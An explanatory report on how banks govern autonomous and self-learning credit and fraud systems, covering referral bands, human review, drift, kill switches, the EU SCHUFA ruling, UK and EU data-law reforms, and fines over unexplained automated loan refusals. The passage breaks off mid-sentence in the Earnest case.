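# Autonomous and self-learning decision systems in banks: scope, human review and intervention

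## How banks automate decisions, and what autonomy and self-learning mean

Banks use automated systems to make decisions that staff would otherwise make one at a time, such as whether to lend to an applicant, allow a card payment or place a trade. Statistical credit scoring dates from the mid-twentieth century, and much of what banks run today developed from it. More recently, banks have let the software do more with its own output. *The Mills Review*, by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

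An automated decision is a decision about a customer, payment or trade that takes effect without a person judging it first. A system's scope of autonomy is the set of decisions it may take alone, within limits on amount, customer, product and time. A self-learning system changes its parameters or rules after deployment in response to new data, without a developer making each change. Autonomy and self-learning both make internal control difficult because the bank approves a system on one day, but the system goes on acting, and perhaps changing, for years.

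### One loan application

Suppose a customer asks an online bank for an unsecured loan of £10,000. The software first collects her answers on the application form, her file at a credit reference agency (a company that keeps records of how people repay their debts) and often the recent transactions on her current account. It also checks her identity and looks for signs of fraud.

A model then turns the data into an estimate, usually the probability *p* that she will default within the next year. In a traditional scorecard the estimate comes from a logistic regression:

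ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The *x* values are facts about the applicant, such as her income and existing debt. The *b* values are weights that the developers fitted to the records of past borrowers, and *a* sets the general level of risk. Many firms now prefer gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that it was the most common model type, accounting for 32% of the AI uses firms reported.

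To turn an estimate into a decision, the bank needs a decision rule, which usually has two parts. Policy rules apply whatever the score. For example, they may rule out loans to minors or loans whose instalments would exceed a set share of income. Cut-offs then sort the remaining applicants by *p*. In this invented bank, the software approves anyone below 4% and refuses anyone above 9%. It refers the people in between, meaning it passes them from the automated path to a human reviewer because they meet a set condition.

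The band lies around the default probability at which the bank expects to break even. Suppose the bank earns £600 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £9,400 on one that she does not. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank's expected profit is 600(1 − *p*) − 9,400*p*, or 600 − 10,000*p*, which is zero at 6%. At 4% the bank expects to make £200, and at 9% it expects to lose £300. Near the break-even point, a payslip or a good explanation for an old missed payment can easily reverse the decision, so a reviewer's time is worth paying for. For an applicant at 1%, a review would change the decision only if it uncovered very bad news.

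A bank has to govern both the model, which produces an estimate, and the rule that turns the estimate into a decision. If managers move the upper cut-off from 9% to 8%, applicants between those figures are no longer sent to a reviewer, even though the model is unchanged. A committee that approves only models will miss this change. If developers refit the model and leave the cut-offs alone, different applicants fall on each side of them, and a credit committee that approves only lending policy will miss that. The law does not always separate the estimate from the decision as engineers do. In the European Union, a score can itself count as the automated decision, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case.

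### The referral band and its price

Suppose the same bank receives 10,000 applications in a month. The software approves 6,000, refuses 2,500 and sends the other 1,500 to reviewers, who spend 20 minutes on each, or 500 hours in total. If one employee can do 120 hours of careful review a month, the bank needs slightly more than four reviewers. The software decides the remaining 85% of applications without anyone reviewing them.

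The bank can widen or narrow the band by moving the cut-offs. How many applicants this adds or removes depends on how their estimates are distributed, and the table uses one plausible distribution.

| Referral band (estimated default probability) | Approved automatically | Refused automatically | Referred | Review hours | Share no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 6,600 | 2,900 | 500 | 167 | 95% |
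| 4% to 9% | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 85% |
| 3% to 12% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 70% |

Each percentage point of applications that moves into the band adds about 33 hours of review a month. Narrowing the band to 5–7% saves two thirds of the reviewers' time, but staffing budgets don't show the effect on applicants. Each month, 400 applicants who would have gone to a reviewer are refused automatically. If reviewers used to approve a quarter of such applicants, 100 customers a month lose a loan they would have had. The other 600 who leave the band are approved automatically, including some whom a reviewer would have refused.

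Widening the band without hiring more reviewers can weaken the review. If a bank refers 3,000 cases to the same staff, the share of decisions that nominally involve human judgement doubles from 15% to 30%, but reviewers have only 10 minutes for each case, half as long as before. A tired reviewer with a queue may simply confirm whatever the system recommends.

### Who has to act before the decision takes effect

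This section defines a system's autonomy by who must act before a decision takes effect, because vendors use "autonomous" too loosely for the word to be useful. Four arrangements are common.

Under prior review, often called "human in the loop", a person must approve the proposed decision before it takes effect. The 1,500 referred applications are handled this way. Under supervisory monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts alone while a person watches and can step in. Card fraud is the usual example: the software blocks a payment in a fraction of a second, and an analyst who sees blocks piling up at one supermarket chain can release them. Under review on request, a person reconsiders an automated decision if the affected customer asks. The bank might offer that to the 2,500 people it refused. Some decisions get no review at all. These would include most of the 6,000 approvals,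 since few customers complain about getting a loan, even if they will struggle to repay it.

So the same software runs at three different degrees of autonomy in one month. A good description of its autonomy has to specify the type of decision and the number of customers on each path.

Human oversight also depends on speed. A blocked payment does little harm if an analyst releases it within minutes, but after an instant transfer to a fraudster, the money is gone by the time anyone reviews it. When a system makes hundreds of decisions a second, the person on the loop can only monitor totals and rates rather than judge individual cases. Regulators seem to accept this. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, the commission wants controls in proportion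 to an application's authority and potential impact, and does not require manual approval of every output or action.

### How much banks let software decide

The latest official evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Its questions on autonomy concern AI agents, which are systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through software tools. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with little human involvement in real time. The shares add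 up to 150%, so evidently many firms run more than one kind of agent.

80% of respondents have deployed agents somewhere, mostly for office productivity and writing code. But no more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or plan to in the coming year.

The 2% figure needs careful interpretation, though. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, the detailed findings draw on 105 full responses, and the results describe those firms, not the whole sector. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and the respondents also include insurers and investment firms. An ordinary credit model like the one in the example is not an agent, so a bank that refuses thousands of people a month by scorecard could truthfully report having no autonomous agents.

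The 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, with 118 respondents, covered AI uses in general. Respondents reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but involves a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of uses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2% reported in 2026, which is a share of firms rather than of AI uses.

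Neither survey counts decisions, which is the number a customer would care about. The invented bank has one AI use in lending, and by the 2024 definitions it would probably rank as semi-autonomous, because ambiguous cases go to a person. Yet 85% of its applicants get an answer that no person has judged. Global figures don't count decisions either. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), put adoption of agentic AI at 57% of financial technology companies and 45% of traditional institutions. These rates count a firm whose agent only drafts memos the same as one whose agent moves money.

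### Four degrees of learning

Systems also differ in how they change after approval. A fixed model keeps the parameters it had when it went live. It is the easiest kind to check but the most exposed to drift. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. For example, a scorecard fitted during years of low interest rates may rank borrowers badly once their mortgage payments have doubled.

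The common remedy is scheduled retraining with approval. Every year or quarter the developers fit a new version on fresher data, test it against the old one and ask for permission to replace it. Because a person decides on each change, the system is not self-learning.

Dynamic recalibration removes that person. The software re-estimates the model's parameters automatically while the model is in use. A mild form adjusts only the general level *a* in the equation above. Suppose the model predicted an average default rate of 4% and the latest figures show 5%. The software raises *a* by about 0.23, which multiplies every applicant's odds of default by roughly 1.26. An applicant who was in the reviewers' queue yesterday with an estimate of 7.5% now has an estimate of 9.3% and is refused automatically. The lending policy has not changed, and no employee has made a decision about her or people like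 her.

Continuous learning goes further and updates the weights with each new outcome. For a logistic model the standard update is *b* ← *b* + η(*y* − *p*)*x*, where *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if she repaid. The step size η sets how much one case can change the weights. A large η lets the model adapt quickly, but it also lets a run of unusual cases, or false ones planted by a fraudster, distort the model just as quickly. Reinforcement learning is also at this end of the scale. Such a system chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more, for instance by raising customers' credit limits where this has produced income. To learn, it must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and here it tries them on real customers. If the reward counts interest but not customers' distress, the system will tend to favour people who stay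 in debt.

Fast learning is difficult in lending. A default within twelve months can take that long to appear, so even a model that updates daily learns from last year's borrowers. Worse, the bank observes repayment only among people it approved. If the model wrongly refuses a whole group, the bank never sees whether its members would have repaid, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. Fast learning is easier in fraud detection because customers usually confirm or deny a payment within days.

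It is hard to establish how common self-learning systems are in banks. Automation with dynamic models made up 2% of AI uses in the 2024 UK survey. In a poll of 300 banking leaders by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, 36% said that they continuously retrain or update their AI models, as reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The poll is weak evidence about self-learning itself, because that wording could cover regular, approved retraining and because SAS sells software for managing such risks. Only 19% of the same banks monitor drift in real time, so at least 17% continuously update their models without real-time drift monitoring.

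A model can also change without learning. Many banks rent models from outside suppliers, which may replace the version in use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a public-private group that advises on AI in finance complained that suppliers introduce updates, often at short notice, and that firms have limited control over them.

### Autonomy and learning are separate

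Banks have long had systems that are autonomous or self-learning but not both, though people often confuse the two ideas. The scorecard in the example can stay fixed for three years and still decide 8,500 applications a month by itself. A money-laundering model might update itself every night but only rank suspicious transactions for an analyst, who decides on each one she opens.

If an analyst has time to review only 200 of 1,000 alerts, the system's ranking in effect decides the other 800. A learning model that only advises can therefore change outcomes from one week to the next by changing which alerts it ranks lowest. Autonomy and learning still call for different controls. An autonomous system needs limits on what it may do and people able to reverse its decisions, while a learning system needs limits on how far it may move from the version the bank approved. A system with both properties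 needs both kinds of control, and its errors can grow between inspections.

### Checking the model and dividing the work

Validation is a check by people independent of the developers that a model is sound and fit for its use. For a credit model, the validators would examine the data, rebuild parts of the calculation and test the model on applicants the developers had set aside. They would check whether about five in a hundred borrowers with an estimated default risk of 5% had defaulted, and whether that also held for the young and the self-employed.

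A bank uses a fixed model in the form that validators examined, but a self-learning system may no longer be in that form within a week. Validators therefore also have to assess the update process, including which data may enter, how far a parameter may move before someone must review it, and which tests follow each update. Supervisors in the United States, Britain and Canada address self-updating models in their guidance on model risk.

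The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at three meetings the Bank held with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants said model validation in its present form would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They thought that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer tenable for the most complex models, and that risk management should put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They may well be right about the technology, but they also work for firms that would like faster approvals. Participants also said that cautious risk departments can hold up AI projects, though they did not agree on whether the caution was excessive.

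Banks can't examine every model with equal care, so they grade models by materiality, meaning how much harm an error could do. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms to rate their AI uses on size (such as the money at stake or the number of customers), purpose, importance to business decisions, and potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Firms rated 62% of their uses low, 22% medium and 16% high. These are self-assessments, and the definition mostly covers harm to the firm, so wrongly refusing one person a loan would barely affect a rating, however much it harms the applicant.

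Banks divide responsibility among what they call the three lines of defence. The business department that uses the system is responsible for its decisions and their results. Risk control sets limits, validates the model and can withhold approval. Internal audit checks that both have done their jobs. In practice, the division is less clear. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms held executive leadership accountable for AI uses, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named business users. Most firms named at least three accountable persons or bodies. When three parties are accountable for a cut-off, it may be unclear which of them should have noticed that it was wrong.

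### Ways of stepping in

Suppose that on a Monday the invented bank's income supplier changes a data field, and the bank's system starts reading monthly pay as weekly pay. Applicants' incomes then appear more than four times as high as they are, and automatic approvals rise from the usual 200 or so a day towards 270.

A reviewer who notices an absurd income in a referred case can override the system, which means deciding against its output and recording why. An override corrects only that case, but several overrides for the same reason can alert the bank to a wider problem if someone reads the records. A limit takes effect even if no one has noticed a problem. For example, if the bank caps automatic approvals at 230 a day, the next application after the cap is reached goes to a person. A pause holds new decisions while staff investigate.

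Restoring an earlier version of the model, the natural response to a bad update, would not help here because the fault is in the data and the earlier version would read the same inflated incomes. With a self-learning system, the bank must also have kept its old versions and know when the problem started. If it does not know when, it may restore a version that had already learned from the corrupted data.

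A kill function stops the system at once and cancels its unfinished actions, in this case the approvals that the bank has not yet paid out. Money already in customers' accounts stays there. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said AI agents may need such controls. The share of banks that have them is uncertain. The poll by SAS, Microsoft and FT Longitude found that 42% lacked defined kill switches. The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* gives a much higher figure, but that figure also refers to failure reporting.

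Monitoring has to come before any of this, and it is where UK firms are weakest. DIGIT reports that 94% of full respondents to the 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) also notes that controls are stronger before deployment than after it. This is a moderate weakness for a fixed model but a more serious one for a self-learning model, because most of the effort comes before the model has begun to change. The FCA has seen the problem in its own testing. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the poor practices that the regulator described in October included firms not adapting their monitoring as their systems changed.

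Once the system is off, the bank needs a fallback to take over, which can be an earlier model, fixed rules or manual work. Manual work is often impossible. Reviewing all 10,000 applications by hand at 20 minutes each would take 3,333 hours a month, nearly seven times what the bank has staff for. The bank can realistically either use simple fixed rules with low loan limits or make customers wait a long time, and someone must decide which beforehand. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch isn't a control unless it has been tested in production. He said a bank also needs a rehearsed plan covering who has the authority to stop a system, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is and who informs the regulator and the customer.

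## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as an automated decision

A bank that wants people to review its automated decisions has to know which steps in its process count as decisions. The leading EU ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

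### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders and other firms information on how likely people are to pay. It scores people on the assumption that they will behave like others with similar characteristics. A woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

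SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores. It would not disclose which facts went into the calculation or how much weight each carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, whose judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender decided, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind her score to OQ, because it would not be taking an automated decision. The lender might have to explain it but couldn't, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court suspended the case and asked the Court of Justice who was taking the decision.

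### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition, so customers don't have to claim it, and a company can break it even if nobody complains.

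Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. At the invented bank in the previous section, the article covers the 2,500 applicants the software refuses each month. It probably also covers the 6,000 approvals, since a loan agreement has legal effects.

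A bank may still take such decisions if it can rely on one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the customer and a data controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how personal data are used.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The customer has given explicit consent.

A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the decision, that law must guarantee at least the same rights. The customer can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

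The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religious belief and trade union membership. A bank may base an automated decision on them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in both cases. These rules matter to lenders that read applicants' current-account transactions, because a payment to a clinic or a union may reveal this information.

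### Why the judges treated the score as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice noted that, under the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person from her data. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Such a score therefore affects the applicant significantly, even if the bank issues the refusal.

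SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the firms that used its scores, but the judges rejected this view, the National Law Review explains. They thought that accepting it would encourage companies to evade the rules. One company could carry out the whole automated assessment and call it preparation, another could formally take the decision, and neither would give the applicant an explanation. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* says that, as a result, the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

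The judges looked for full automation in SCHUFA's calculation, not in the bank's procedure. A clerk at the bank therefore can't make the score a partly human decision, because SCHUFA's software has already calculated it before she opens the file. Her conduct still matters because it shows how strongly the bank draws on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives a similar reading, in which people may have taken part in the banks' decisions but followed the scores almost every time.

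The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases" and did not test it. It also did not set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. An agency might sell the same score to one bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off and to another that barely looks at it. On the Court's reasoning, the agency makes an automated decision only when it supplies the bank that applies the cut-off, and it may not know which bank does.

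### Three lenders and one score

Suppose three lenders buy scores from the same agency. Each receives 1,000 applications a month, 300 of them from applicants who score below its cut-off.

At one lender, a clerk opens every file and has the power to disagree with the score, but she always follows it, so all 300 low scorers are refused a loan. Article 22 clearly covers this score. The lender's refusal is very probably an automated decision too, because the clerk's review has never changed an outcome, but the Court of Justice did not have to rule on that question.

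Another lender's clerk departs from the score in 15% of cases and records her reasons. That makes 150 departures a month, and their effect depends on where they fall:

| Where the 150 departures fall | Low scorers refused | Does the score determine refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| All are refusals of people with good scores | 300 of 300 (100%) | Yes, as fully as when the clerk confirms everything |
| 15% of low scorers and 15% of good scorers | 255 of 300 (85%) | Disputed: the judges did not say whether 85% is "almost all" |
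| All are approvals of people with low scores | 150 of 300 (50%) | Probably not |

A lender that reports only its overall rate of departures from the score has therefore not shown that it treats low scores independently. Its own decision is easier to defend than the agency's score, because a reviewer with the power to depart from the score does so regularly and explains why. But her notes cover only the 150 cases in which she disagreed, so they don't show whether she thought about the other 850. Experiments would be needed to test whether reviewers in her position exercise judgement.

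The last lender uses the score as one of six inputs, alongside facts such as income and existing debt. If an underwriter weighs all six and none of them has a cut-off, the lender probably does not draw strongly on the score. But the number of inputs doesn't settle the matter, because a formula can give one input more weight than the other five combined. The lender may also have a rule against lending to anyone below a certain score, in which case the score decides the outcome for those applicants, even if it makes little difference to the rest.

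The lender could measure the score's influence by taking last month's applications, replacing every score with the average and counting how many outcomes change. Few people would call the score decisive if 30 of 1,000 outcomes changed, but most would if 400 did. The ruling does not set out this test, so a lender could use the result as evidence but not as a safe harbour. The test also addresses only whether the agency's score counts as an automated decision. If software combines the six inputs and issues the answer, the lender is making a fully automated decision of its own, however little weight it gives to the score.

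### What followed in Germany

The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. The only provision that could do so was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It permits firms to use a score if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and include more than addresses. It also limits which unpaid debts may count against a person. For example, a debt the person disputes generally does not count unless a court has confirmed it.

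The Wiesbaden judges doubted that section 31 was a sufficient legal basis, because it regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The Court of Justice added that a national law authorising automated decisions must include safeguards and comply with the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing, and may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of companies and individuals. If section 31 does not meet these requirements, SCHUFA has been acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

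In February 2024 the German government tried to fix the law by proposing a new section 37a, which covered both the creation and the use of scores and excluded data such as names, addresses and social network data from scoring. The bill lapsed because the Bundestag did not pass it before the February 2025 election. That month the Court of Justice ruled on credit checks again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The ruling concerns what a company must explain to the person it has scored, and does not address how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as an automated decision.

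German regulators saw early that the ruling could apply beyond credit agencies. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because AI systems also often prepare decisions that others take. By that reasoning, a supplier that sells fraud scores to a bank could be taking automated decisions about the bank's customers if the bank almost always blocks an account when its score is high.

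### Does the ruling make ordinary scoring unlawful?

The judgment describes this kind of scoring as prohibited unless an exception applies, so lenders can object with good reason that it makes a routine service unlawful by default. Credit agencies have scored borrowers for decades, and each must now show which exception it meets. The usual reply is that the exceptions for contract, consent and national law are broad enough, but how broad they are depends on who is relying on them.

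The contract exception suits lenders best. An agency normally has no contract with the applicant, but the wording refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could include the lender, so an agency might argue that its score is necessary for the lender's contract. The Court of Justice did not decide this. The harder question is whether automation is "necessary". The invented bank would need about 28 reviewers to judge all 10,000 monthly applications by hand, and it now has slightly more than four. On a strict reading, automation is only cheaper and faster than hiring more reviewers, though on a more practical reading it is necessary because an online bank can't offer quick small loans in any other way.

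Consent is a poor legal basis if an applicant who withholds it gets no loan, since her agreement is then hardly free. A lender can solve this by offering a manual route to anyone who declines, but it must pay staff to run it. National law could give agencies the strongest legal basis, but only if the legislature passes a statute that meets the Court's conditions, and the German attempt shows how easily that can fail. A lender can also rely less on the score, in which case the agency's calculation no longer counts as a decision.

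The objection is right about the default, but lenders can still score people lawfully. The ruling changed little for banks that refuse people automatically, because Article 22 already applied to them. The credit agencies have a stronger complaint, because their legal position now depends on how their clients behave and on exceptions written mainly for lenders.

### The British rules of 2025

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the default by replacing Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping strong safeguards. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA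 world*.

| | EU: Article 22 | Britain: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Special ground needed for ordinary data | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | None, though the bank still needs a normal lawful basis for using the data |
| Special categories of data | Explicit consent, or a law in the substantial public interest, with safeguards | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest combined with contractual necessity or a legal requirement or authorisation |
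| Role of people | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | "No meaningful human involvement" |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

A British lender may therefore use software alone to refuse applicants without arguing that automation is necessary. However, the Act bars banks from making significant decisions solely by automated means when they process the data under the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime. A bank that wants to close accounts automatically on suspicion of fraud needs another lawful basis.

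Much now depends on "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define it, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This resembles asking how strongly a lender draws on a score, but the British test applies to the lender's decision and does not make the score itself a decision. It remains open whether a British credit agency could be taking a decision merely by scoring someone. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

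Parliament wrote a much weaker test into the same section of the Act for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The clerk who confirms every score has that opportunity, so her involvement would be enough under the intelligence services' test. It would almost certainly not be enough under the test for banks, which requires meaningful involvement. The involvement of the clerk who departs from the score in 15% of cases would probably be enough under both.

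*Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by LOTI, London's office for public-sector technology, with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles of human review. Review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty under data protection law. If a clerk's involvement in a credit decision is meaningful, the lender no longer has to offer the safeguards in Article 22C, including human intervention on request. The applicant has already had her human review, before the refusal and perhaps without knowing it. This gives banks a reason to add reviewers who do very little. LOTI insists that review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

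Stevens & Bolton report that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules for consultation on 31 March 2026. Until it is final, the guidance only indicates how the ICO would judge a case like the 15% clerk. With the approval of both Houses of Parliament, ministers can also settle such cases by issuing regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, and they can add to the safeguards.

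In its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that the change removed people's right not to have computers take significant decisions about them, except where special categories of data were involved. A refused applicant in Britain can still demand human intervention and contest the result, and these rights closely match what an EU lender owes under the contract exception. But she can usually dispute only the outcome or missing safeguards, whereas an applicant in the EU can also argue that the bank had no right to automate the decision at all.

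### The proposal to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU data law (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*). One change would bring Article 22 closer to the British model. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says it would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a lender treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision.

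For lenders, the change to "necessary" matters more. The hypothetical bank would no longer have to explain why it doesn't hire 28 reviewers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation by building its business model around it. She works for EDRi, so her objection is not independent of EDRi's, but it is sound, because a bank that chooses to offer loans granted in two minutes has itself made human review impossible. The change would help credit agencies less, unless the courts let them rely on the lender's contract.

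The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since rewritten the proposal several times. Its first compromise, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the European Union, 2026), dates from 20 February and appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May the Council discussed a further draft (Council of the European Union, 2026) whose preamble again mentions a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also noted this addition. The draft still appears to keep the Commission's looser reading of necessity. A company would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but would not have to compare any of them with a human decision.

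This looks like a compromise that formally keeps the prohibition but widens the exception lenders use most. It may not be the final version. The Irish presidency took over the negotiations in July, and European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) traces further drafts up to 2 October. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Public debate has centred on other parts of the package, above all the use of personal data for AI.

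The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position at that point, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* adds that Parliament must do so before negotiations with the Council can begin. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members want to keep the present ones. Until an agreed text takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

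## Refused applicants in Berlin, Hamburg and Massachusetts: explanation and human review

To contest an automated refusal, an applicant needs to know the reason for it and needs someone at the bank with the power to change the result. Authorities in Berlin, Hamburg and Massachusetts have each acted against a company that, in their view, failed to explain its refusals properly. The Massachusetts company, Earnest, is a lender and not a bank, but its refusals worked much as a bank's do.

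### Two German fines

In the Berlin case, a man applied to a bank for a credit card. The bank's automated system collected his personal details, income and occupation, added information from outside sources, and rejected his application without giving a particular reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, according to *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI). He doubted the result and asked the bank to explain it.

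The bank replied with general remarks about its scoring method and refused to tell the applicant why it considered him a poor credit risk. He couldn't tell from the reply whether, for example, he had mistyped his income or an outside source had confused him with someone else. He therefore didn't know what to contest, and he complained to the authority.

BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023), a press release of 31 May, announced that the authority had fined the bank €300,000. The authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR's transparency principle, the customer's right to information about the logic of the decision, and the safeguards that apply when a bank automates a decision under the contract exception. Since the authority cited that exception, it seems to have accepted that the bank could let software decide on credit cards. It objected to how the bank treated the man afterwards.

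The authority increased the fine because of the bank's high turnover and because it found that the bank had intentionally designed its application and information processes this way. It reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach, already changed its processes and promised further improvements. In the authority's view, a bank must tell a refused card applicant which data it used, which factors decided the matter and how the criteria for refusal applied in his case.

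The Hamburg authority dealt with a similar failure two years later. A financial company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not give them the information the law requires. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the authority fined the company €492,000, nearly two thirds of the total amount it had imposed in fines in 2025 by the end of September. The authority set the fine substantially lower because the company worked hard to improve its process during the investigation. Thomas Fuchs, the head of the authority, said that a company whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in terms they understand.

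Both companies accepted their fines, and neither authority announced a finding that the refusals themselves were wrong. A bank with an accurate model can therefore still break the law if it cannot or will not explain how the model used an individual customer's data.

### Earnest and the missing reasons

Earnest makes and refinances private student loans, and it offered personal loans until 2020. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The details come from the settlement agreement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting them.

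Earnest's software worked in three stages. Two early screens could reject an applicant quickly, partly through "knockout rules", fixed conditions that led to automatic refusal. A scoring model then recommended whether to lend to the remaining applicants and at what interest rate. Until June 2023, one knockout rule rejected anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder, before Earnest had assessed their ability to repay.

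Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model also used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often an institution's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest gave some refused applicants false reasons because of how it chose the reasons for its notices. An employee who refused someone had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that the models used, including some related to education, so the employee picked another. Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to infer why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without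 being able to see the model's reasons.

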